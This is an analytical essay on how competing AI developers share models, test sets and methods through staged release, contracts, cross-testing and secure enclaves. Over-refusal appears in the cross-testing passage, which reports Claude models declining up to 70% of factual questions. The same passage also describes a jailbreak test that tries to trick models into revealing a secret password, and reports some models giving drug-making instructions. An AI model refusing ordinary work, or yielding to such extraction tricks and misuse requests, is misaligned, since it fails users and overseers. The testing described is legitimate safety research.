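Whatever B does, A is better off by 3 if it keeps its secret, and the same is true for B. So neither publishes and each gets 0, although each would get 2 if both published.

Von Hippel's steel firms faced much the same temptation, but a firm could stop trading know-how with a competitor that cheated. A company that publishes its methods can punish a cheater only by ceasing to publish, which also punishes the companies that did contribute.

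Outsiders make the problem worse. Suppose each additional company that downloads both methods and publishes nothing costs A and B 1 each in lost sales. With two such companies, A and B gain nothing from publishing, and with three, each has a net loss of 1 even though both published.

Some businesses thrive on models that others paid to train. Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

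Companies still publish models, so the loss of 3 can't be right for all of them. The loss is probably smaller for a developer that is behind, because fewer customers would have paid for its model and publication brings it attention. NVIDIA may even gain from publishing. But this means the owners of the most valuable secrets have the least reason to publish them.

### Publishing less, or later

Before releasing an asset, its owner can leave out the part that would do the most harm. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training, launched in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the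 released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved 81% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for K3. Someone with the right data could also try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot reports that an open model from its competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that instead. Restraint also has a free-rider problem, because a developer that weakens its model takes on all of the disadvantage, while the public's safety still depends on the least careful developer.

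Developers can also delay open release. Seger and colleagues recommended staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, and structured access, in which outsiders can study a model without receiving its weights. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. It gave trusted defenders access first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues judged that it was also strong at building complete attacks. Anthropic never published Mythos's weights, but its caution could only delay the spread of these abilities until another developer published a similarly skilled model.

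The amount of time depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

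Open models lag further behind in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in October. In the summer, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real gap is larger.

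These figures also suggest that six months after a model's launch, rivals can already download others with most of the same abilities. A developer that published its model then would lose much less than by publishing at launch, though the weights might still reveal something about how it builds its newer models. Rivals would also gain less, so a delay long enough to protect the developer leaves little worth pooling.

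Developers can share more freely where secrecy gives them little advantage. Suppose A and B each have a method for preventing dangerous accidents instead of a method for training better models. Using the other's method is still worth 5. But a company that publishes now gains 1 instead of losing 3, because its method helps prevent an accident at its competitor that would damage customers' confidence in both. Each company then does better by publishing, whether or not the other does, and if both publish, each gets 6. Testing protocols are often like this, and so may be designs for chips and verification tools, which rivals have more reason to trust if they can inspect them.

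## The case for contracts

An owner that would lose too much by publishing an asset can still let a chosen rival use it under a contract. The rival promises to use the asset only in agreed ways, and the owner can sue if it breaks the promise. Companies already know how to write contracts, and the other arrangements depend on them too. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum share threat reports under a signed agreement, and most open-weight models come with a licence. But a contract doesn't physically prevent the rival from misusing what it receives, so it works only if the rival expects to lose more than it gains from misuse.

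### Seven instruments

| Instrument | What it does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Forbids the recipient to disclose what it sees or use it for another purpose | The owner has to notice a leak and prove where it came from |
| Licence with a field-of-use limit | Allows one kind of use, such as finding security flaws, and no other | Permitted and forbidden uses can look alike from outside |
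| Terms of service | Set the same rules for every customer, such as a ban on building a competing model | A customer who loses access may return under another name |
| Joint venture | Puts the parties' assets into a company they own together | Each side's staff learn from the other's, and a separation is messy |
| Escrow | Leaves an asset with a neutral agent, who releases it only after an agreed event, such as the owner's bankruptcy | Both sides have to trust the agent |
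| Audit rights | Let one party, or an expert it appoints, inspect the other's records and computers | The expert may see unrelated secrets, and the other party may hide the evidence |
| Liquidated damages | Fix in advance the sum that a party owes for a breach | Courts won't enforce a sum far above the likely loss |

Most agreements combine several of these. A developer that lets a competitor run its secret test set could use a confidentiality agreement to bar the competitor's staff from passing on the questions, and a licence to allow scoring but not training. An audit clause would let an outside expert search the competitor's training data for copies of the questions. If the expert found any, the owner would struggle to prove in court how much money the spoiled test set had cost it, so the parties might agree on liquidated damages at the start.

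Trade-secret law gives an owner some protection even without a contract, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep the secret. But the law doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, or from buying a product and working out how it was made. A contract can forbid this kind of reverse engineering, which matters for AI because a customer can learn a lot by studying a model's answers.

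### What a contract can cover

A contract can cover almost anything, including conduct that no machine can check. A program can limit how many questions a competitor asks a model, but it can't tell whether the competitor's engineers discuss the answers with the team building a rival product. A contract can require the two teams to stay apart. It can also require a company to report a leak within three days or delete its copies when a project ends. The parties can amend these rules as they learn what goes wrong, and a judge can consider what they meant if the wording is unclear.

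Companies keep their promises partly to avoid losing future business. The steel firms that von Hippel studied traded know-how without formal contracts. In his arithmetic, a firm gains 3 more by cheating than by swapping fairly, but it loses the 2 it would have gained from each later swap. After missing two swaps, it is worse off than if it had swapped fairly. A contract adds legal penalties to this loss of future business. It also makes cheating easier to recognise, since both sides have written down what counts as cheating.

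### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 as a choice between a certain gain and an uncertain punishment, and the same reasoning applies to a breach of contract. Let G be what a company gains by breaking its promise, p the chance that the other side detects and proves it, and D what the company then loses. The contract deters a breach if

p × D > G.

Suppose a company would gain 20 by breaching a contract but pay a penalty of 100 if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is 10, so the breach is profitable. If audits raise that chance to 30%, the expected penalty rises to 30 and the company does better by keeping the contract.

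The parties could also try to raise the penalty. At a 10% chance of detection, any penalty above 200 would be enough. But American courts generally refuse to enforce liquidated damages out of proportion to the expected loss, so a contract can't set D much above the harm the breach would do. Lost future business can add to the penalty, as can American trade-secret law, which lets a court raise the total award to as much as three times the damages for wilful and malicious theft. The following table uses invented numbers to show how high p must be if the breach costs the owner 100.

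| Gain from the breach | Damages of 100 | Damages of 100 and lost business of 60 | Triple damages of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 20% | above 12.5% | above 7% |
| 50 | above 50% | above 31% | above 17% |
| 100 | impossible | above 62.5% | above 33% |

The bottom row describes direct competitors for the same customers, where one company gains whatever the other loses. Ordinary damages can't deter a breach between them, because even a company certain to be caught would only have to give back its gain. Contracts therefore work worst between the companies with the most reason to fear each other, unless something other than ordinary damages deters a breach. The penalty also can't exceed what the company in breach can pay, so a start-up with no money may not fear a lawsuit at all.

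Damages are meant to compensate the owner as well as deter the rival, but compensation helps only a little, so most of a contract's value has to come from preventing theft. In the earlier illustration, a company with a competitor's c of 0.6 could accept at most a 4% chance of losing an asset worth 100. If it had a 30% chance of recovering the full 100 in court, its expected loss from a theft would fall to 70, and it could accept a 5.7% chance.

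### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited exchange in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, the online service programmers use to send requests to a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to let the tests run, but neither handed over any weights.

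In one of OpenAI's tests, the tester gave the model a secret password, told it not to reveal it, and then tried to trick it into doing so. For example, the tester asked for a poem whose first letters spelled the password, and added that the password was not "mushroom". Opus 4 noticed the trick and wrote a poem that spelled out "mushroom". Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on this set of tests. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although part of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. On factual questions chosen to provoke errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements.

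Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned and rated o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had designed many of its tests around them. It still found the exercise useful, partly because Anthropic had tested situations that OpenAI hadn't made a priority, such as whistleblowing.

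The companies tested only released models. They left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet launched it, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. This kept the risk low, because Anthropic could already query o3 as an ordinary customer, whereas early access to GPT-5 would have shown it what OpenAI was about to sell. But it also meant the tests came too late to affect the release of the models tested, and GPT-5 had launched by the time the results appeared.

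The tests themselves were less well protected. Anyone who tests a model through its developer's service sends the questions to the developer's computers, so each company had to trust the other not to keep the questions and train on them.

That same summer, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called a breach of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety tests and benchmarks. Anthropic enforced its terms immediately and without going to court, but it could only take away future access, and OpenAI kept whatever it had already learned.

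### The binding agreement that fell through

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were negotiating a contract for their tests. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the draft would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. It would also have barred each company from retaining the other's data from the tests, which would have dealt with the problem of the exposed questions.

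*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) recounts that the companies reached the formal contracting stage and then dropped the agreement for unknown reasons. Ehsan suspects that lawyers worried about liability. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, said that liability in such a case "would be enormous". Musk thought this would help cross-testing work, but it may also lead a company's lawyers to advise against signing.

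This explanation is only a guess. The 2025 tests also produced a written record of each company's weaknesses, and both companies chose to publish it. Ehsan's broader argument is more convincing. A company that reveals where its model fails is harmed immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. Ehsan concludes that, because of this free-rider problem, cross-testing will probably have to become compulsory. He also warns that two dominant companies that certify each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

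### Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further in April 2026 and gave competitors access to a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, along with several security companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

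Project Glasswing works like a licence with a field-of-use limit. According to Tarre's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026), partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of usage. In return, partners were to share what they learned (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic promised to pass on lessons to the whole industry. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join once they met entry requirements.

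No program could enforce the central condition by itself, because an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and one who wants to exploit it may ask the model for the same thing, such as a working attack that proves the flaw is real. They differ in what they do next. A contract can forbid exploiting the flaw, and a company like Microsoft would risk its reputation and a great deal of money by breaking the agreement.

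Anthropic also had less to lose than it would in most exchanges. Partners could use the model without receiving its weights, and Anthropic could withdraw access. Anthropic also benefits when Google and Amazon are more secure, because it runs its models in their data centres, so c in the earlier formula was probably negative for this kind of use. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which shows that competitors can gain a lot from such an arrangement, but not that Anthropic would have lent the same companies its model to help them build better chatbots.

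### Microsoft and OpenAI

Competitors do sometimes share models for profit. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and built many of its AI products on OpenAI's models, yet in its 2024 annual report it listed OpenAI among its competitors. The two have renegotiated their agreement several times. Their joint statement of October 2025 set out terms that divided OpenAI's assets by type and by date:

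- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.
- It could use OpenAI's confidential research methods only until 2030, or until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first.
- It had no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.
- It was free to pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI had been declared, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models.

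The terms put the strictest time limit on research methods, perhaps because methods help build the next model as well as the current one. The panel replaced an earlier arrangement in which OpenAI's board would have decided when the company had reached AGI, and so when some of Microsoft's rights ended. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake in that decision, so neither could easily let the other make it.

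Shared ownership also reduces the temptation to cheat. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%. If Microsoft could earn 50 through a breach that cost OpenAI 100, its shares in OpenAI would lose 27, leaving a net gain of 23. A damages award of 100 would cost Microsoft only 73, because those shares would gain 27. The award would deter Microsoft if the chance of being caught were above about 32%, compared with 50% if it had no stake. However, most competitors don't hold stakes this large in each other, and competition authorities might object if they did.

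Apple and Google announced a narrower agreement in January 2026. Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini, and its AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. The deal gives Apple a better model and Google revenue from a company that competes with it mainly in phones.

### Breaches that nobody sees

These agreements protect a model's owner best while the owner can monitor how others use it. Once a company has handed over a dataset or explained a training method, it can seldom see what happens next. A competitor's next model may be better because its engineers used the method or because they thought of something similar, and inspecting the finished weights rarely reveals which. A customer who trains a model on another model's answers is also hard to detect, since each request may look ordinary.

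Audit rights are meant to raise the chance of detection, but AI developers are wary even of auditors they choose themselves. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, citing Reuters, reported in October 2026 that both companies had tried to control what independent safety evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. Companies this protective of confidential information are unlikely to let an expert appointed by a competitor search their training data.

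### Knowledge that leaves with staff

Employees can carry secrets to a rival without copying any files. This is harder to prevent in California, where most of the leading American developers are based, because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. A developer can still forbid departing staff to use its secrets, but an engineer who knows that an approach failed can't forget it, and can save a new employer months by not suggesting it.

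Many trade-secret disputes in the industry therefore concern people who changed jobs, as Apple's dispute with OpenAI does. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's source code and other secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it didn't show that OpenAI had encouraged the alleged thefts or used the secrets, but allowed xAI to file a new version. So even an owner who can show that a former employee took files may have trouble proving that the new employer did anything wrong.

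Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had better evidence and some luck. Its engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 confidential files in December 2015, shortly before leaving to found a company that Uber later bought. Waymo became suspicious a year later, when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Waymo sued in February 2017. Uber settled a year later by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million, but denied using Waymo's secrets.

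### Damages that come too late

Waymo's case took more than two years from the download to the settlement. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was only about three months behind the best public closed models. If a frontier developer's lead lasts months and a lawsuit takes years, the court will be compensating the developer for an advantage it would have lost anyway. By then, the developer may also have lost customers and investors whom money can't bring back.

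A court can act faster by ordering a company to stop using a secret while the case continues. This works well for a circuit board, which the company can redesign. It is harder to apply to a model already trained on stolen data, because deleting the data leaves the model unchanged. The court would have to make the company withdraw the model or retrain it, and a judge may hesitate to do that before the facts are clear.

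These problems are worse across borders. An American developer that wins a judgment against a Chinese company with no property in the United States may have little hope of collecting the money. No court can force rival states to pay, so a treaty between them has to rely on other penalties.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to put internal controls on their models, hire independent external auditors, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

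Unlike a contract, the accord came with no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that ignores it owes the other five nothing, so D consists only of embarrassment and whatever the government might do in response. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, so it is hard for a rival to notice a broken promise.

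The accord originally had no deadlines either. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord probably exists partly because it is loose. Six competitors signed it, but two of them couldn't complete a binding contract for a much smaller exchange. The accord may also lead to something firmer, since its text suggests that turning the steps into law could make sense. Meanwhile, the auditors will need access to secrets that the accord doesn't protect. If two of the companies hire the same auditing firm, each will want a contract that stops the firm from telling the other what it has seen.

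## The case for a shared hardware root of trust

A contract can forbid an auditor from telling one developer what it saw at another, but the auditor has still seen it. Rivals could avoid this by running the test in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which runs code and processes data sealed off from everyone, including the machine's owner. Many recent processors and AI chips can create one. One developer could send in a secret model and the other a secret test set, and they would get back only a score.

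Before sending anything, both developers would need proof that the enclave is real and runs the right program. The chip provides this through remote attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. It signs the statement using its hardware root of trust, a key the maker built into the chip. The developers therefore have to trust the maker, but they can trust each other and the machine's owner much less.

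### How one test would run

Suppose company A has an unreleased model and its competitor B has a secret test of 1,000 questions. They rent a machine with a secure enclave from a cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the following steps. The way the owners release their keys comes from *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide.

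1. During manufacture, the chip's maker burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. A and B agree on the program that will run the test. Both read its source code, build the finished program from it and compute the program's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character.
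3. The machine starts. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the test program, computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
4. A sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, A's number and a new public key that the enclave has just created. B requests its own report with its own number.
5. Each company checks the signature against the maker's certificate, looks for its random number, and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.
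6. A has already uploaded its weights in encrypted form, and B its questions. If everything matches, A encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. B does the same with the key to the questions. Only the enclave can read either key.
7. The program decrypts the weights and questions inside the enclave, runs the test and releases the agreed result, for example that the model answered 712 questions correctly. Then the enclave shuts down, which destroys the key that protected its memory.

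If B secretly added a line to the program to copy the weights to a disk, the hash would change and A would withhold its key. A report recorded before someone tampered with the machine would contain the wrong random number. If the cloud company copied the machine's memory during the test, it would get only encrypted data. Whichever company rents the machine gains only the power to switch it off.

### Why enclaves appeal to rivals

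A model can answer a question only if its weights and the question are in readable form in the same place. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs start from this fact and describe three parties with something at stake: the model owner, the data owner who sends questions, and the service provider who runs the machines. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the data owner wants to hide the questions and answers. The service provider wants to assure both that it can't read the weights, questions or answers.

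Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for a situation in which each party regards the others as attackers, and an attacker may control everything outside the enclave. An enclave suits direct competitors better than a contract because it makes the secret harder to take, while a contract relies on damages that may not deter them. It also avoids the main weaknesses of an intermediary, since it has no staff for a rival to hire and leaves no store of secrets to steal after the test.

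Prevention matters for test sets, for example, because the questions can end up in a developer's training data by accident, even if a contract forbids the developer to keep them. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined.

Regulated firms have a different reason to be interested. A hospital that is not allowed to send its scans elsewhere could run a developer's model on a machine in its own building. The developer would release the key that decrypts the weights only to the machine's secure enclave, so the hospital could use the model but not copy it.

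The same design could also restrict a developer's own staff. For dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights in enclaves from the start of training, so that even the company that owns them can't read them directly. They note that the research institute RAND strongly recommends enclaves, once they are available, for weights that need protection from the most capable attackers, including states.

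This still requires some trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues say a cloud company could defeat the system only by colluding with the chip's maker, which they think customers can often regard as unlikely. Their argument depends on the maker keeping its keys safe and on the chip resisting attacks by people with physical access to it.

### Agreeing on the program

The finished program may differ from its source code, so reading the code isn't enough. If A builds the program alone, B can't be sure that A hasn't added something that reveals B's questions. If B builds it, A has the same worry about its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, a process that produces an identical program whoever runs it. One company publishes its version, the other builds its own, and they compare the two.

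The owners also have to decide where to keep their keys. The most convenient place is the cloud company's key service, which can release a key automatically when it receives a valid report. But anyone who broke into A's administrator account could change the release rules and decrypt the weights outside the enclave. A could build and run its own key server instead, though a mistake in how it checks reports could release the key to a fake enclave.

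The program itself may contain secrets, which is a harder problem. The code that runs A's model shows how A designed it, and B's grading code may show what B is looking for. Even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers enclaves for this kind of test.

Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code. Even a secret model consists of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, found in public software libraries. The enclave could check that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. B would then know that A's hidden code can't pass on the questions, without learning what the code does.

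Another approach is to lock the secret code in a sandbox, a closed area within the enclave with no access to the network or shared files. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, built such a system for joint training. This matters for pooling because rivals often want to train models together as well as test them. For example, a biotech company could train a drug-design model on the records of several hospitals. Each hospital's data has its own enclave, where the company's code calculates how the model should change. Results leave only through a filter that adds random noise to hide individual patients. The company never sees the records, and the hospitals never see the model or its code. The sandbox and related checks added 3.6% overhead to training one model.

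### The cost in speed

Enclaves slow AI work down a little, mainly because the ordinary processor and the AI chip have to encrypt what they send each other. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one machine with the protection on and off. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, the protection slowed a language model's text processing by about 1% to 3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% with standard software. They blame the larger slowdown on avoidable settings. The protection didn't affect the chips' calculating speed, energy use or usable memory.

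Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in a low figure. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also reports "minimal" losses on its newer B300 with a model of 397 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Both sets of results show small losses, but a company that simply switches the protection on may see much larger ones.

The slowdown also depends on the workload. Suppose encryption adds one millisecond to every step of a calculation. A 5-millisecond step that handles a single short question becomes 20% slower, while a 100-millisecond step that handles hundreds of questions together becomes only 1% slower. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports this pattern on NVIDIA's H200 chips, where the slowdown was large for small batches and short inputs and shrank as they grew. Secret tests are well suited to enclaves because the evaluator can usually submit all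 the questions at once. A chat service has less time to collect questions into a batch. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on, so a provider would need some extra machines.

Large models raise a further difficulty because they need many chips that constantly exchange data. The H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or the fast links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). To use several H100s securely, an operator has to send their exchanges through the ordinary processor, which is slower. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips, including the B200, encrypt both the memory and the links. Asad and Grunseid found that the slowdown then grows with the share of time the chips spend on these encrypted exchanges.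 Even so, speed is no longer a strong objection to using enclaves for tests. If a test costs $10,000 to run, a 3% slowdown adds about $300, which is probably less than the legal fees for negotiating the test.

### A rehearsal with public assets

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the procedure with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI had published years earlier, as a stand-in for its own secret models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of its secret tests.

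Each side also prepared a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could use the mock versions to write the test program without seeing the real model or questions. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and approved the program. The enclave, on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, ran only that program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the run took under two hours once the model and dataset were in the enclave. By OpenMined's own figures, writing and approving the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, most of it spent agreeing on what the machine should do. That total includes the 71 seconds it took to transfer the assets, run the test and return the result.

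Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and that larger models would require "significant engineering work". This seems to overstate what the trial proved. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full design, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Most importantly, both assets were already public, so neither organisation had to decide whether to trust the enclave with something valuable.

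### The first test with real secrets

Google DeepMind took that step with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). OpenMined again supplied the software. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

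This is much better evidence than the earlier trial provided, because a leading developer's security staff and lawyers agreed to put a commercial model in the enclave. It still falls short of a test between rivals. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and Google judged it too much work to replace for this project, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, although its source code is public. Google's own service both signed and verified the attestation report.

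Google therefore owned the model, ran the machines and checked the proof that the machines were safe. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted it, and nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions. But the arrangement protected Google's weights from the evaluators better than it protected the questions from Google. If OpenAI owned the questions, it would probably want to check the proof itself or have someone other than Google check it.

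The scale was also modest. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the next milestone is to use many machines with encrypted connections between them. AVERI's staff received the model's answers to grade, and an evaluator can learn more about a model from its answers than from one overall score.

As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Trask, Messing and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. That would help companies that already want to cooperate, but a developer could still refuse to approve a test that might embarrass it. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that can require access for important research.

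### Paying for a secret before seeing it

Enclaves could also help with Arrow's disclosure problem, in which a buyer can't judge a secret without learning it. Stephenson and colleagues model a seller with an invention and a buyer who could earn more from it. Suppose a small AI company has found a better training method. It can earn 20 by using the method itself, but a larger company with more chips could earn 100.

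| | Small company gets | Large company gets |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the method secret | 20 | 0 |
| It reveals the method and the large company doesn't pay | 0 | 100 |
| They make a deal at a price of 60 | 60 | 40 |

The small company expects the large one not to pay, so it says nothing and ends up with 20, although both could have done better.

In the proposed solution, each company sends an AI agent into an enclave to negotiate. The small company's agent shows the whole method to the other agent, which could test it, perhaps by training a small model. The agents then bargain over the price. The method is worth 100 to the large company and 20 to the small one, so the deal creates an extra 80. If they split this equally, the small company gets 20 + 40 = 60. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the method to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes everything,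 including what the buyer's agent learned, whereas a human negotiator couldn't promise to forget the method.

Letting the agent see everything also protects the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants something that can lift 10,000 pounds, receives proof that the seller's product can do it, and discovers after paying that the product is an elephant. An agent that had seen the product would have known which further questions to ask.

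### When the agents make mistakes

AI agents can misjudge what a secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues model this by adding a random error to the buyer's offer. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and the buyer's agent should pay 60% of the value. Without errors, the buyer gains 20 on average. The seller's agent refuses the deal if the offer is too low, and the buyer loses part of its gain if the offer is too high.

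Even modest errors sharply reduce the buyer's expected gain. If errors are spread evenly between −10 and +10, half the offers are too low and those deals fail. In the other half, the buyer overpays by 5 on average and gains 15, so its expected gain falls from 20 to 7.5. With errors of up to 40, the average overpayment is 20 and the gain disappears. Stephenson and colleagues find that the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 60 if it limits what its agent may spend. The buyer can also tell its agent to offer slightly more than 60%, so that a small error doesn't make the deal fail.

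They describe the system as robust because both sides still do better than with no deal. That is true in the model, but the model treats errors as random and unrelated to the invention's complexity. An agent is more likely to misjudge a complicated training method than a simple one. A seller could also write its description to mislead the buyer's agent, which would make overpayment more common than underpayment.

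An enclave can also protect a secret only up to a certain value. Stephenson and colleagues assume that someone who runs an enclave might break into it if the secret is worth enough, compared with the penalty and the chance of getting caught. They propose raising this limit by dividing a secret among enclaves from several providers, so that several of them would have to conspire. A seller whose invention is worth more than the raised limit should reveal only a part worth less. This may work for a training method, because one trick can be useful without the rest, but half of a model's weights are of little use to anyone. The framework therefore fits the most valuable AI assets least well.

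Direct competitors face another obstacle, because the buyer's success can hurt the seller. The model avoids this by making the buyer an investor. Suppose instead that the large company would use the method to take customers worth 90 from the small one. The small company would then need at least 110 to make up for those customers and the 20 it could have earned alone, but the large company would pay at most 100. An enclave would let them find this out safely, but they still wouldn't make a deal.

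### Approved code can still leak

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If A and B both overlook a line of code that writes the questions to a public log, the questions will leak even though the chip correctly reports that the enclave is running the approved program.

Subtler mistakes are more likely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in how a program reads its input can let an attacker take control of it. In A's case, the input is a file of questions written by its competitor, B. The file could look like a test but exploit such a flaw to make the program put pieces of the weights in its results. Every hash would still match, because B would have changed only the data. A short, simple program and a fixed output format, such as one number between 0 and 1,000, give an attacker fewer openings.

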